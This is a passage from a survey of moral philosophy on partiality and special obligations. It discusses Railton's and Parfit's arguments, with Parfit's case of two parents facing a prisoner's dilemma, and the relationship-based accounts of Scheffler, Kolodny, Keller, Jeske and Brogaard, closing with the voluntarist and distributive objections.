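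Railton replied that whether a theory is true and whether people should believe it are different questions. Suppose an all-knowing demon would punish humanity horribly unless everyone followed Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory, but this would not make the theory false. Railton thought it begs the question to insist that a true moral theory must be fit to teach openly, since teaching is an act with consequences like any other. Chappell (2023), in *The abusability objection*, also questions whether harm from accepting utilitarianism would count against the theory.

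Railton is right that a true theory could be dangerous to believe, but his demon example makes it harder to predict where reflection leads. A person might reason her way to an impartial theory, conclude that she would do more good without it, and deliberately return to her old loyalties. Those loyalties would then have survived only because she had stopped reflecting on them.

Juan's case is less extreme, and Railton thought that Williams had exaggerated how much a consequentialist would have to keep out of mind. The tennis player shows that someone can know his devotion is useful and still be devoted. But the player's two aims seldom conflict, since playing with love and playing to win require much the same strokes. Juan faces a conflict whenever he buys a ticket to see Linda and remembers the well. He would probably find it easier to enjoy the journey if he didn't think about the theory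 too often, though he may not need to hide it from anyone.

### One child against five

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Special Obligations Objection*, give a current version of the utilitarian defence. Suppose a parent can save either her own child or five others. They hold that the right act is to save the five, because each of them matters as much as her own child. But they hold that the right *attitude* is for a parent to love her child and even feel a special obligation to protect the child, because children do badly without such parents. A parent with this attitude will probably save her own child. Chappell and Meissner follow Parfit in calling this "blameless wrongdoing", a wrong act that comes from a motive it was good to have.

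In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Portmore notes that utilitarianism would require him to sacrifice his own child's life for even the smallest net gain in impersonal good. He used to be a utilitarian. He gave the view up partly because he believes that people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires, and he could not believe that he had decisive reason to sacrifice his child for such a gain.

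Chappell and Meissner reply that anyone who gives her own child extra weight has to say how much. If she would save her child rather than a billion others, her view is monstrous. If she would not, she must switch at some number, and they ask what could be special about it. Scheffler's multiple has the same difficulty, since nothing in his argument favours 10 over 9 or 11. Utilitarians who endorse partial practices can say the line should go wherever it would do the most good.

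This advantage is real but limited. Arriving late can be rude even though nobody can say exactly how many minutes late makes a person rude. Similarly, a mother might be quite sure that she may put her daughter before two strangers but not before a million, without believing that a precise number separates the two cases. The utilitarian's line may be exact in principle, but nobody knows where it is either, as Chappell and Meissner acknowledge when they say that how partial people should be is a tricky empirical question.

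The many cases in which saving a stranger's life would cost little are harder for parents than those that weigh five lives against one. Railton thought that the number of such cases depends on politics as much as on ethics. Where a government pays for disaster relief, citizens don't have to keep interrupting their lives to provide it, and may only get in the way if they try. He concluded that consequentialists should put much of their effort into building institutions that let people attend to their families with a clear conscience. Until those institutions exist, however, the money Juan spends on his fare to visit his wife would still pay for a well that a village lacks.

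### Duties that someone could reassign

Chappell and Meissner also describe a way to keep special obligations as a practice. The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested in 1988 that special obligations are general duties that people have divided up. Everyone has a duty to see that children get proper care, and the best way to carry it out is to make particular adults responsible for particular children. This gives parents duties, not just permissions. It also explains why the responsibility returns to everyone else if a child's parents have died or are abusing her, which many partialists leave unexplained.

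But a duty that rests on a division of labour can be reassigned. Suppose a couple down the road would raise a woman's son slightly better than she would, even after counting the distress of moving him. On Goodin's account, she no longer has a reason of principle to keep him. Some consequentialists try to avoid this by treating people's care for those close to them as good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this only changes what she should maximize. If a father could get two other fathers to visit their children by never visiting his own, he would have to stop visiting.

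For this reason, Jeske argues in *Consequentialism and Partiality* that what matters is how a theory justifies partial behaviour, not how much of it the theory can justify. Hare, Railton and Jackson all agree with Godwin about how it is justified. A woman who accepts one of their theories on reflection can still love her brother and be ready to put him first, and she will have good impartial reasons not to train herself out of it. But she can no longer think that she owes him this simply because he is her brother. Under Scheffler's prerogative, she could favour him without an impartial reason, but she still could not say that she owed it to him.

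None of this proves that such an obligation doesn't exist, since Railton says he is working within a consequentialist framework, not trying to establish it. Chappell and Meissner are similarly careful, and write that utilitarianism looks much firmer if one treats impartiality as the default and partiality as what needs special justification. Ross, for one, would have questioned that starting point.

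## Parfit's argument that partial morality defeats itself, 1984

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued against common-sense partiality without treating impartiality as the default. He published the argument first in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) and at greater length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It appeals only to parents' existing concern for how their own children fare. Parfit argued that when all parents put their own children first, as common-sense morality requires, those same children can end up worse off.

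### Direct collective self-defeat

Parfit describes moral theories by the aims they give people. Utilitarianism gives everyone the same, agent-neutral aims, but common-sense morality gives each mother the agent-relative aim that *her* children do well. A theory is *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone in some group successfully follows it, they will thereby achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if none of them had followed it.

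The word "successfully" separates direct from indirect self-defeat. When Hare's equally caring mothers look after children badly, Parfit would call the failure indirect, because it comes from their motives. In direct self-defeat, the failure comes from people's acts, even though everyone does exactly what the theory tells them to do.

Unlike common-sense morality, a theory that gives everyone the same aims can't defeat itself in this direct way. If the members of a group together produce the best possible outcome, none of them could have improved it by acting differently, so all of them have followed the theory.

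### Two parents who cannot communicate

Suppose that Maria and Tom are strangers who cannot communicate. Maria has a daughter and Tom has a son. Each parent can give their own child 1 unit of benefit or give the other's child 2. Parfit only ranks the outcomes, but numbers make the structure easier to see:

| | Tom helps his son | Tom helps Maria's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria helps her daughter** | Daughter 1, son 1 | Daughter 3, son 0 |
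| **Maria helps Tom's son** | Daughter 0, son 3 | Daughter 2, son 2 |

Maria's daughter gets one unit more if Maria favours her, whatever Tom does. She gets 1 instead of 0 if Tom favours his son, and 3 instead of 2 if he doesn't. The same is true of Tom and his son. So if each parent does what is best for their own child, each child gets 1, although each would have got 2 if neither parent had favoured their own.

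This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In Parfit's telling, two suspects each get ten years if both confess and two years if both stay silent, but each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does.

Parfit accepted that cases with only two parents are unlikely, but thought versions with many people were common. In one example, poor fishermen are overfishing a declining stock. Each man's children will be slightly better fed if he doesn't limit his catch, whatever the others do, but all the children will be much worse fed if none of the men limit their catches. Lawyers who put their own clients first and governments that put their own citizens first can face the same problem.

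### Why self-interest escapes the objection

Selfish people face prisoner's dilemmas too, but Parfit did not think this refuted the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests. An egoist can say that each person does best for herself by following the theory. She suffers from other people's selfishness, not from her own. If egoists had to choose a code for schools to teach, it would be rational by their own theory to vote for some version of morality, but they never offered egoism as a code for everyone to follow together.

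Parfit thought that defenders of common-sense morality could not say the same, because on most views a morality answers the question "How should we all act?" A Kantian mother asks what she could rationally will everyone to do. Someone who sees morality as an agreement asks which rules people would accept. Neither could easily recommend a rule that leaves each child with 1 when each could have had 2.

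Whether it would be wrong to neglect one's own child in this case is the question in dispute, so it does not answer Parfit to say that people should not do wrong even to get better results. Parfit added that the duties of common-sense morality are not "a set of pointless rules, intended merely to test our obedience", since people have duties to their children partly because it matters what happens to the children.

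Parfit also denied that he was assuming consequentialism. An impartial observer might regret that the two children have 2 units between them when they could have had 4, but Maria regrets that her own daughter has 1 when she could have had 2. Because the argument appeals to Maria's concern for her own child, it is harder for a partialist to dismiss than Godwin's or Singer's.

### How Parfit revised common-sense morality

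Parfit's revision applies only where common-sense morality defeats itself. In those cases, he thought, everyone should ideally do what would be better for everyone's children. Maria should help Tom's son, and Tom should help her daughter. Since some people won't cooperate, Parfit added a practical rule that each person should stop giving priority to her own family if she believes that enough others will do so too. "Enough" means the smallest number of people who can, by cooperating, make their own families better off than if nobody cooperated.

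Suppose ten parents each have one child and one unit to spend. A parent can spend it on her own child or put it into a common fund, which turns it into 3 units and shares them equally, so that each child gets 0.3. If nobody contributes, every child has 1, and if everybody does, every child has 3. With three contributors, the contributors' children get only 0.9 each, but with four they get 1.2. At least four parents must therefore contribute for their children to do better than if nobody had, and a mother who expects three others to contribute should join them.

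Contributing still leaves her child worse off than if she kept her unit, since the child would then have that unit plus 0.9 from the fund, or 1.9 in all. Parfit asks her to contribute because the four parents together are doing better for all four of their children. If she didn't contribute, her child would benefit at the expense of the contributors' children.

Parfit thought common-sense morality goes wrong here because it considers each person's act in isolation. If two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither man's shot affects whether he dies. But both act wrongly, because together they kill him. Parfit thought a parent makes a similar mistake if she considers only what she herself does for her own child.

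The revision removes all priority for one's own, but only in these cases. Parfit also considered a simpler theory on which everyone would always promote everyone's loyalties taken together, but he admitted his argument could not establish it. Most people might do better by their families under such a theory, but some would do worse. He compared those who would do worse to rich people with bodyguards, who could accept a world in which nobody helps strangers. One could ask the rich to choose behind a veil of ignorance, but Parfit was addressing people who already accepted common-sense morality, and he thought he could not demand this of them.

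He also made an exception for love. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each parent can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save one of their own, two children live when six could have. Parfit thought parents who love their children might find it impossible not to save their own, and that it would still be better for them to have such love. But he didn't think love prevented people from contributing to most public goods, and he thought governments should be able to stop favouring their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country involved.

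### What common sense already requires

The fishermen could agree to limit their catches, or vote for a government that would enforce a limit. Parfit noticed that such solutions don't require a change in morality. If Maria and Tom could talk, Maria's duty to her daughter would require her to promise to help Tom's son if Tom promised to help her daughter in return. Parfit took this as a sign that common-sense morality comes close to supporting his revision.

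Arthur Kuflik argued in 1986 that common-sense morality already contains the revision Parfit proposed. Adams (1989) endorses Kuflik's argument in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*. Common-sense morality requires the fishermen to make a joint effort to limit their catches. By its standards, a man who keeps fishing freely while enough others hold back is also acting unfairly. Adams reports that Parfit conceded this point.

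The concession is damaging because Parfit had claimed to find a mistake in what most people believe. He and Kuflik agree about what the fishermen should do, but if Kuflik is right, the fishermen can reach that conclusion just by applying the ideas of fairness they already have, without becoming more impartial in principle.

Parfit could still cite Maria and Tom, who cannot make promises to each other, but his own practical rule gives them little help. It tells Maria to help Tom's son if she believes Tom will help her daughter, and she has no grounds for believing this if she knows nothing about Tom. The revision makes a practical difference only when people can't reach an agreement but can predict that enough others will cooperate. Even then, a sense of fairness might lead them to cooperate without the revision.

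### Results for the child and care by the parent

The argument also depends on what a special obligation requires a parent to aim at. Tom can help Maria by feeding her daughter if Maria's aim is that her daughter be well fed, but not if her aim is to look after her daughter herself. Parfit agreed that there may be some things a child should receive from her own parents, but he thought the problem could arise there too. Suppose Maria can either free one hour to spend with her daughter or free two hours for Tom to spend with his son, and Tom has the matching choice. If both choose time with their own child, each gets one hour when each could have had two.

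Adams replied that Parfit was still treating parental care as an outcome for people to bring about. A doctor who wants to do the best for her patients might aim to do so over her whole career, and neglect today's patient to earn money for equipment that will help future patients more. Adams calls this an *outcome-aim*. Or she might have an *action-aim*, which is to do her best for the patient in front of her, even if this means doing less for patients later. If Maria's duty gives her only an action-aim, she has fulfilled it by doing what she can for her daughter now, even if another policy would have given them more time together.

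This explains the doctor's duty well, but it is less convincing about the hungry children. In Ross's example, keeping a promise deprives somebody else of a slightly larger benefit, and Ross could say that the promise matters more. When every fisherman puts his own children first, he and his neighbours together harm the children whom the duty is supposed to protect. Each father could insist that he did his duty and that his neighbours' fishing was to blame, but the children would still be hungry.

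Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, adds that the argument does not apply to the parts of common-sense morality that concern rights or following rules. Nor does it apply to duties to provide comparative goods, which depend on how someone does relative to others. If two parents each want their child to come top of the class, they cannot both succeed by helping each other's child.

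### Whether a morality must succeed collectively

Adams also questioned why a morality should have to succeed when everyone follows it perfectly. He called this requirement "implausibly romantic", since nobody expects perfect compliance with any morality, and thought it more relevant to ask what happens when a society teaches a code to people who will follow it imperfectly. Parfit had been more lenient with consequentialism, which he thought could be true even if it would be better for people not to believe it. He could reply that consequentialism does not defeat itself when people successfully follow it. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why only failure under perfect compliance should count against a morality.

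The problem also arises outside family loyalty, as with the duty not to kill. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that can prevent either one of their own killings or two of the other's. If each aims to kill as few people as possible, each must take their own drug, and each will kill two. If they treated each other, each would kill only one. Most people would say that Charlie and Debbie should treat each other, not that the duty not to kill rests on a mistake.

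Hammerton defends Parfit's revision and thinks one can extend it to this case. He argues that it corrects a failure to consider what people do together, so it is not arbitrary. *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024) instead argues that morality is self-defeating in some cases, as are rationality and other standards for what people ought to do. If that is right, self-defeat alone cannot show that a moral theory is false.

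A partialist could accept Parfit's revision without becoming an impartialist. Maria can want the exchange with Tom for her daughter's sake, and keep her side of it because breaking it would be unfair to Tom. She would then treat his son as well as an impartial person would in this case, without believing that his son has the same claim on her as her daughter.

### How often everyone would gain

Parfit wrote that there are "countless" cases in which everyone's family would do better if nobody gave their own family priority. Adams doubted that this holds in most cases where favouring one's own seems justified, because usually some families would gain and others lose.

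Suppose Tom can still give his son 1 unit, but can give Maria's daughter only 0.5. If both parents favour their own child, each child has 1. If each helps the other's child, Tom's son has 2 and Maria's daughter has 0.5. Common-sense morality does not defeat itself here, because the exchange would be worse for Maria's daughter. Parfit's revision therefore lets Maria put her daughter first. Someone who added up the benefits impartially would tell both parents to help Tom's son, which would give him 3 units and Maria's daughter nothing.

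Singer's donor is in much the same position as Maria, since refugees in Bengal can do little for the donor's children in return. Parfit's argument therefore gives the donor no reason to favour her own children less. When he discussed what rich people owe the poor, Parfit appealed to consequentialism instead. He thought it would require each rich person to give away almost all of their income, since others will give little. But he suggested that consequentialists might blame people only for failing to give a much smaller share, such as a tenth, because blaming nearly everyone would make blame ineffective.

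## Relationships as a source of reasons, 1997 to 2025

Parfit took parents' concern for their own children for granted and asked what happens when everyone acts on it. In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Scheffler returned to the question of what justifies such concern. The prerogative he defended in 1982 had only permitted a woman to save her brother, but he now argued that she may owe it to him and that the duty comes from the relationship itself.

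### What it is to value a relationship

Scheffler starts from non-instrumental valuing, or valuing something for its own sake. A man who values his squash partner only for the exercise can replace him with anyone who plays about as well. If he also values the friendship for its own sake, then when the partner breaks a leg, he will see a reason to visit him that other club members don't have. In a later essay, *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler says that a disposition to see such reasons is part of valuing a relationship. Someone who saw no reason to visit would be wrong to claim that he valued the friendship.

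The argument runs as follows:

1. To value a relationship non-instrumentally is, in part, to see the other person's needs as giving one reasons that one would not have had without the relationship.
2. People have good reason to value some of their relationships in this way.
3. So they have good reason to see themselves as having special reasons to help certain people.
4. So some special reasons are real.

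Step 2 is about what people have reason to value, whether or not they value it. A man who has grown bored with his sick mother may still have good reason to value his relationship with her, and if so he still owes her a visit. Under the prerogative, he would have owed her nothing once he stopped caring. A woman can value a relationship she has no good reason to value, such as one with a man who despises her, and then her sense of duty to him is mistaken.

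The argument doesn't get from reasons to duties on its own. Someone who loves playing the drums has a reason to practise that other people lack, but as Lange points out, he does nothing wrong if he gives the drums up. If he abandons a friend in trouble, he wrongs the friend. Surely the difference is that a friend, unlike a drum kit, can have a claim on him. But an impartialist will want to know why the friend's claim is stronger than a stranger's, and the meaning of "valuing" doesn't explain that.

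### From seeing a reason to having one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ends its version of the argument at step 3, with the claim that people have good reason to *see* themselves as having special obligations. Hare and Railton could agree, since they thought the world goes better when people see their families as special. Similarly, if optimism helps people recover, a patient may have good reason to believe she will recover, but that reason is not evidence that she will.

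Scheffler therefore needs reasons of another sort. Suppose a woman has good reason to fear a dog because it bites. Fearing the dog involves seeing it as dangerous, and the fact that it bites makes it dangerous as well as making her fear reasonable. If her brother's place in her life makes it reasonable to value their relationship in the same way that the dog's biting makes it reasonable to fear the dog, then she is right to see his needs as giving her special reasons, and step 4 follows. But Godwin would not grant step 2 on this reading. He thought a relationship deserves no weight of its own, so he would say people have reason to value it only for its effects.

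The argument is unlikely to convert a strict impartialist. But it does show that strict impartialists, who deny that their friendships give them any special reasons, can't consistently keep valuing those friendships for their own sake. Many people who find impartial principles plausible have probably not noticed this.

Scheffler went further in a 2010 essay, *Morality and Reasonable Partiality*. He argued that a morality that rejected partiality altogether would oppose our nature as valuing creatures, because valuing particular people and relationships is one of the most basic ways in which human beings value things. An impartialist might answer that people nearly everywhere also value revenge, and morality is none the worse for opposing that. Scheffler could reply that someone who gives up revenge still has plenty to live for, but it is much less clear that someone who gives up every attachment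 to particular people does.

The reply is good, but it supports the claim that people need attachments better than it supports the claim that attachments show them real reasons. It also does little against Railton, whose theory allows the devoted husband Juan to go on loving his wife and implies only that he is sometimes mistaken about what he ought to do for her. Scheffler's claim is most damaging to Godwin, who in 1793 did want people to stop caring about the word "my".

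### Which relationships qualify

If only some relationships give people special reasons, partialists need a way to tell which ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Scheffler's view with an imaginary West Side Reading Group, which counts everyone in the neighbourhood as a member and expects them all to attend. The group is harmless, and a well-read resident might benefit herself and the others by going. On Scheffler's account, she would seem to have reason to value her membership, but she surely breaks no obligation by staying at home.

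This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the good that she and her neighbours would get from the meetings is an instrumental reason to value the group, and Scheffler's argument requires a reason to value it for its own sake. But he would then have to explain why she has such a reason with her brother and not with the reading group.

Niko Kolodny answers that relationships such as friendship have final value, meaning they are worth valuing for their own sake, and that their history explains why. Brewer-Davis describes Kolodny's example of two travellers. One gets help from many different people along the road. He owes each of them thanks, and once he has repaid a favour he can move on. The other gets the same help from a single companion, and his reason to care about this companion doesn't end when he repays the help.

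Kolodny's principle of *resonance* holds that the right response to a shared history resembles the right response to the separate encounters that make it up, but also reflects the importance of having shared them all with one person. For example, one kindness calls for gratitude, so years of kindness from the same person call for something like loyalty. He adds a similar principle that people who have pursued the same aim or attended the same school have reason for solidarity.

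One can tell whether a relationship qualifies by asking what its encounters call for. Passing someone at a train door calls for nothing. If one partner abuses the other, the encounters call for resentment on one side and amends on the other. The victim has no reason to go on submitting, despite their long history together. The reading group does not qualify because the woman who stays at home has no history with it.

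A test based on encounters has more trouble explaining duties at the start of a relationship. A father holding his daughter for the first time has shared almost nothing with her, but few people would say that his duty to her has yet to build up. Brewer-Davis raises the separate worry that each encounter in an ordinary friendship may be trivial. Two colleagues might become close over a weekly coffee although no single meeting mattered. She suggests that encounters matter because they let people influence each other's thoughts and feelings, and that this influence connects two people more deeply when it continues for years.

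### The fraternity and the pirates

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed in 1986 that groups generate obligations when they are true communities, meaning that they meet four conditions. Members must regard their responsibilities as special to the group, owed by each member to every other, part of a wider concern for one another's well-being, and showing equal concern for all members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a white supremacist organisation could meet all four conditions.

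Kolodny discusses pirates and prison gangs, whose members come together to harm outsiders. He thinks what they do together calls for guilt and amends, so their relationship does too. Brewer-Davis replies that most relationships are mixed. One pirate may have nursed another through scurvy, and the second may have carved the first a peg leg. Those acts call for gratitude, and Kolodny's principle doesn't specify how to combine these encounters with the plundering.

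A relationship may give its members reasons to do some things for each other but not others. Suppose that Rob sat at Dean's bedside for a week when Dean was ill. Rob now needs a lift to his own hospital appointment, and he also wants help forcing a black family out of the street. Their history gives Dean a reason to provide the lift, but it is hard to see how it gives him any reason to help attack the family, since nothing Rob did for him made it acceptable to mistreat them. Anyone who says instead that Dean has a weak duty to take part, which the family's rights outweigh, would have to explain why a shared plan to mistreat people creates even a weak duty to help with it.

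This solution judges the fraternity by a standard that has nothing to do with loyalty, and an impartialist may object to that. But a condition on a reason is different from its source. A promise to commit murder doesn't bind anyone, but it doesn't follow that the duty to keep ordinary promises comes from the wrongness of murder. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, make a similar point against Scheffler. They accept that some relationships are valuable for their own sake, but hold that this value is always conditional, and so are the responsibilities that come with these relationships. A partialist can agree, provided that the impartial conditions only limit the reasons and don't create them.

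### Keller on the drowning wife

Partialists also disagree about what the special reason is. Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, compares three views, which one can apply to a husband who sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can reach only one of them:

- On the **projects view**, he should save his wife because his life with her is one of the things he has built his own life around.
- On the **relationships view**, he should save her because of their marriage, which either has a value of its own or simply gives him reasons.
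- On the **individuals view**, he should save her because *she* is in danger and she matters.

Keller defends the individuals view. The projects view, which he associates with Williams, explains a husband's reason to rescue his wife in terms of the husband himself. Keller thinks the relationships view also focuses on the wrong thing, since a husband in this position would normally be thinking about his wife, not their marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a man who saves a drowning friend. On the relationships view, he seems to do so because the death would end their friendship. A wife might prefer being rescued by someone else to being rescued by her husband for a similar reason.

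On Keller's view, the marriage still explains why the wife's danger gives her husband a reason that other people lack. Philosophers call such a background condition an enabler. Rain, for example, is a reason for someone to take an umbrella only if she is going out. Going out is not a further reason to take the umbrella, since on a dry day it would be no reason at all, but it enables the rain to be one. Keller thinks the marriage enables the wife's danger to be a special reason for her husband in much the same way.

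Keller's objection works against someone who thinks the husband should aim to preserve his marriage. But suppose his wife has left him and their divorce becomes final tomorrow. He can no longer preserve the marriage, but their twenty years together may still give him a strong reason to save her. A defender of the relationships view can easily accept this, because on Kolodny's account the reason comes from the history the couple already share. Lange also notes Kolodny's reply about focus, that the relationship can be the source of the reason while the husband attends entirely to his wife.

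The individuals view has a harder problem with the stranger, who matters as much as the wife and is in just as much danger. Keller can say that the husband lacks the relationship that would turn the stranger's danger into a reason for him. But this can't mean that the stranger's danger gives him no reason at all, because he would clearly have to save the stranger if his wife were safe on the bank. In *Partiality, Agent-Relative Reasons, and the Individuals View*, Löschke (2014) argues that Keller's account of agent-relative reasons is misleading, and that this weakens Keller's case for the individuals view.

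Several philosophers, including Löschke, have since suggested that relationships intensify reasons. The stranger's danger and the wife's danger give the husband reasons of the same kind, but the marriage makes the reason to save his wife stronger, perhaps strong enough to become an obligation. This view keeps an attractive feature of Keller's, that the reason is about the wife, and also lets everyone's danger count. It fits emergencies better than loyalty. Nobody has a weak reason to be loyal to every stranger, so friendship can't produce the duty of loyalty by strengthening one. An impartialist will still ask why a marriage should make a reason stronger.

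Keller's main evidence for the individuals view is what it is like to act for someone one loves. Metapsychology's critical review of *Partiality* quotes him as saying that the view puts people's reasons "exactly where they appear to us to be". But this experience also seems to support the relationships view. A woman who leaves work early to meet a flight, for example, will say, "I have to pick her up because she is my mother."

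Keller does reply to people who doubt the appearances altogether. In a passage quoted by Lange, he writes that it would be "depressing" if people were systematically misperceiving their reasons in the clearest cases of partiality, and that it is hard to imagine an argument that could convince them of this. Being depressing doesn't make the claim false. The difficulty of imagining such an argument is better evidence that they aren't misperceiving them, since people are entitled to trust a strong appearance until they have grounds to doubt it. Godwin and Sidgwick thought they had provided those grounds.

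### Jeske on reasons without a deeper ground

Diane Jeske thinks partialists have been too quick to look for a deeper basis for these reasons. According to *Rationality and Moral Theory*, a review of her 2008 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that "reasons of intimacy" are foundational. They don't come from other reasons, independent values or people's motives, and people know about them by direct intuition. A woman asked why a friend's trouble gives her a reason to help can answer that he is her friend, and there is no deeper explanation to give.

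Every moral theory has to stop justifying its claims somewhere, as Sidgwick's did with the principle of benevolence, so stopping here is not a refusal to argue, though it can sound like one. But a gang member can also claim that his reasons to favor his gang need no further justification. Jeske avoids the worst of this problem by restricting the reasons to intimate relationships that people enter voluntarily. A drawback is that a woman would have no such reason to help her brother simply because they have the same parents, though she would have one if the two of them had built a close relationship.

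Jeske's *The scope and limits of partiality* (2024) is the most recent book-length defence of the relationships view. She argues that consequentialist attempts to accommodate partiality don't address the basic questions about reasons to care for intimates. She also argues that Keller and the defenders of the projects view fail to make a compelling case for abandoning the relationships view. This claim is modest but fair if the best objection to the relationships view is that it directs attention to the wrong thing.

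In the book, Jeske also makes a concession that matters more to the dispute with Godwin. She holds that people have fundamental reasons to help anyone in need, intimate or not, and that reasons of intimacy alone therefore cannot justify people's actual practices of partiality. She counts relationships with animals among the intimate ones, so a man can have a reason to pay for his old dog's operation that he would not have for someone else's dog. That reason doesn't settle whether he should pay, because the same money might do a great deal for people who are hungry.

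### Brogaard on love as the ground

Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, agrees with Jeske that some special obligations don't come from general ones, but thinks more can be said about where they do come from. In one of her arguments, Xander owns two identical cars and has promised to lend one to his wife, Cordelia, and the other to his building contractor. Each of them has an essential business meeting the next day, fifty miles away in opposite directions. Then a thief takes one of the cars. Brogaard thinks that Xander's promise to Cordelia excuses him from lending the remaining car to the contractor, but that his promise to the contractor doesn't excuse him from lending it to Cordelia. The promises are alike, so she concludes that the marriage makes the difference.

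An impartialist could accept the verdict but explain it differently. Spouses usually rely on each other more than clients and contractors do, and Cordelia would probably be more hurt if her husband let her down. Brogaard stipulates that the marriage is the only relevant difference, but it is hard to imagine a marriage while holding everything else constant. Some readers may also doubt the verdict. The contractor could point out that Xander had promised him a car too, and that Xander's feelings for Cordelia don't help him feed his family.

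Brogaard's case against treating every special relationship as a source of duties is stronger. Brogaard imagines that Felix has agreed to give a lecture and asks to be excused because his mother is in hospital. The organisers will normally accept this, but not if she is there for her regular Botox injections, if Felix put her there by poisoning her coffee, or if she has a restraining order against him. In all these cases she is his mother and she is in hospital. Brogaard argues that Felix is excused in the ordinary case because his visit would do her good and this really matters to him.

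Brogaard concludes that only loving relationships give rise to special obligations. Two capable adults have such a relationship if each wants to promote the other's interests and respect the other's values. These desires must be strong and lasting and must shape each person's plans, and each person must regard the other as irreplaceable. This account deals well with the case of Lucy, whose partner Rick abuses her and cares nothing for her. Lucy doesn't owe Rick loyalty on this account, even if she thinks she does, because the love is not mutual.

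But if mutual love is required, people seem able to escape a duty by ceasing to love. A grown son who stops caring about his mother would no longer have a special obligation to visit her, although he might still owe her something out of gratitude. Many people would say that his coldness is what makes his failure to visit so bad. Scheffler's account handles this case better, because the obligation depends on whether the son has reason to value the relationship, not on whether he does value it.

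### Duties that nobody agreed to

In his 1994 lecture, published before the argument about valuing, Scheffler set out two objections to special obligations. The voluntarist objection is made on behalf of the people who are supposed to have these obligations, which can be heavy burdens. Nobody chooses her parents or siblings, and on this view, membership in a family or group can't bind anyone by itself. A person must have done something voluntary, such as accepting the responsibilities, entering the relationship or at least accepting its benefits.

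One response is that special obligations rest on a hidden agreement. John Locke argued in 1690 that people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying the use of land under its rule. The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 1979 that silence counts as consent only if people know that someone is asking for it, know how to refuse and can refuse without serious consequences. Children don't meet these conditions. Friendship is a better candidate, because people build it through many small choices. But a hidden agreement doesn't explain obligations to a mother or sister, because people are born into those relationships.

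A partialist can instead question why consent should be necessary. The man who passes Singer's pond never agreed to be the nearest person to a drowning child, and hardly anyone thinks that this excuses him. Voluntarists therefore have to explain why special duties require consent if general duties don't. They can answer that, without this requirement, other people could bind someone simply by giving her a role, as the reading group tries to do and as some families do to their daughters. Scheffler's second step may provide a better safeguard. A daughter has no good reason to value a relationship that consists in obeying her brothers, so she owes them no obedience. She can accept this and still think that she owes her mother a visit.

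Voluntarism also gives awkward results about parents. In an earlier example, a man learned that he had a ten-year-old daughter. He had never accepted responsibility for her, because he hadn't known she existed. David Archard argued in 2010 that people who cause a child to exist must make sure somebody looks after it, though they need not do so themselves. That seems about right for the man's minimum duty. But this duty comes from what he did, not from any relationship, so an impartialist could accept it.

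### A, B and C

The distributive objection is a complaint on behalf of everyone outside the relationship. Scheffler imagines a society of three people, A, B and C, who at first owe each other the same duties. A and B, but not C, then join what he calls The In Group and acquire special duties to each other.

Suppose that A, B and C each have six hours a week for helping others. At first they each divide their time equally between the other two, so everyone receives six hours of help. Then A and B join a group, and each gives five hours to the other and one to C, while C still gives three to each of them. A and B now receive eight hours each and C receives two. A and B also have the pleasure of belonging to the group, which C lacks. The objection is that a moral requirement to give A and B more help needs a justification, since they already have that advantage.

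A common reply is that A and B can owe each other more without owing C any less. Each could still give C three hours and use their own spare time to give the other two extra hours. C would still receive six hours, while A and B would each receive eight and give eight. C would then have little to complain about, unless it is unfair for anyone to have a friend C doesn't have.

But extra effort can't solve every conflict. Suppose B and C are both drowning and A can reach only one of them. Before A and B became friends, A would have had to toss a coin. Now A must save B, so C's chance of rescue falls from one half to zero. C, who has no special ties, must still toss a coin if A and B are drowning. A partialist has to accept this result. Her best reply is that C would have the same priority with a friend of his own, but that does little for C if he has no friends.

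Forming a group with D would not solve C's problem if A and B are rich and C and D are poor, because each pair would help only its own members and the money would stay with A and B. Scheffler notes that many people take this concern seriously when the groups are countries, and he sees no reason to exempt families whose members spend lavishly on each other and ignore the poor.

Defenders of special obligations sometimes answer that close relationships are among the greatest goods in life, that nobody could have them without a commitment to put the other person first, and that morality must therefore allow such commitments. Scheffler thinks this fails to meet the objection, which starts from the fact that relationships are so rewarding. The answer would also show only that A *may* favour B, and C would still want to know why A *must*. Adding that A and B agreed to favour each other doesn't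 help either, because their agreement makes C no better off.

The objection is much stronger against some favours than others. If A spends an evening at B's bedside, C loses little, and nobody else could give B quite the same thing. If A buys B a second house, the money could have gone to C, who needs it more. C's complaint is therefore a good reason to limit what people may spend on those close to them, but a weaker reason to deny that B's illness gives A a special reason to visit.

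Scheffler did not try to refute either objection in the lecture. He thought that the objections express ideals of freedom and equality that most people share, and that most people also believe in duties they never chose. A person who reflects on her loyalties will therefore find that her own convictions support both sides.

### What reflection would have to show

Reflection could change many of a woman's beliefs without undermining the reasons her relationships give her. She might become convinced that her brother's life is worth no more than a stranger's, that she never agreed to be his sister, and that an ideal observer would care equally about both men. Scheffler, Keller and Jeske can accept all of this. To conclude that her brother's troubles give her no special reason to help, she would have to find that she has no good reason to value the relationship for its own sake.

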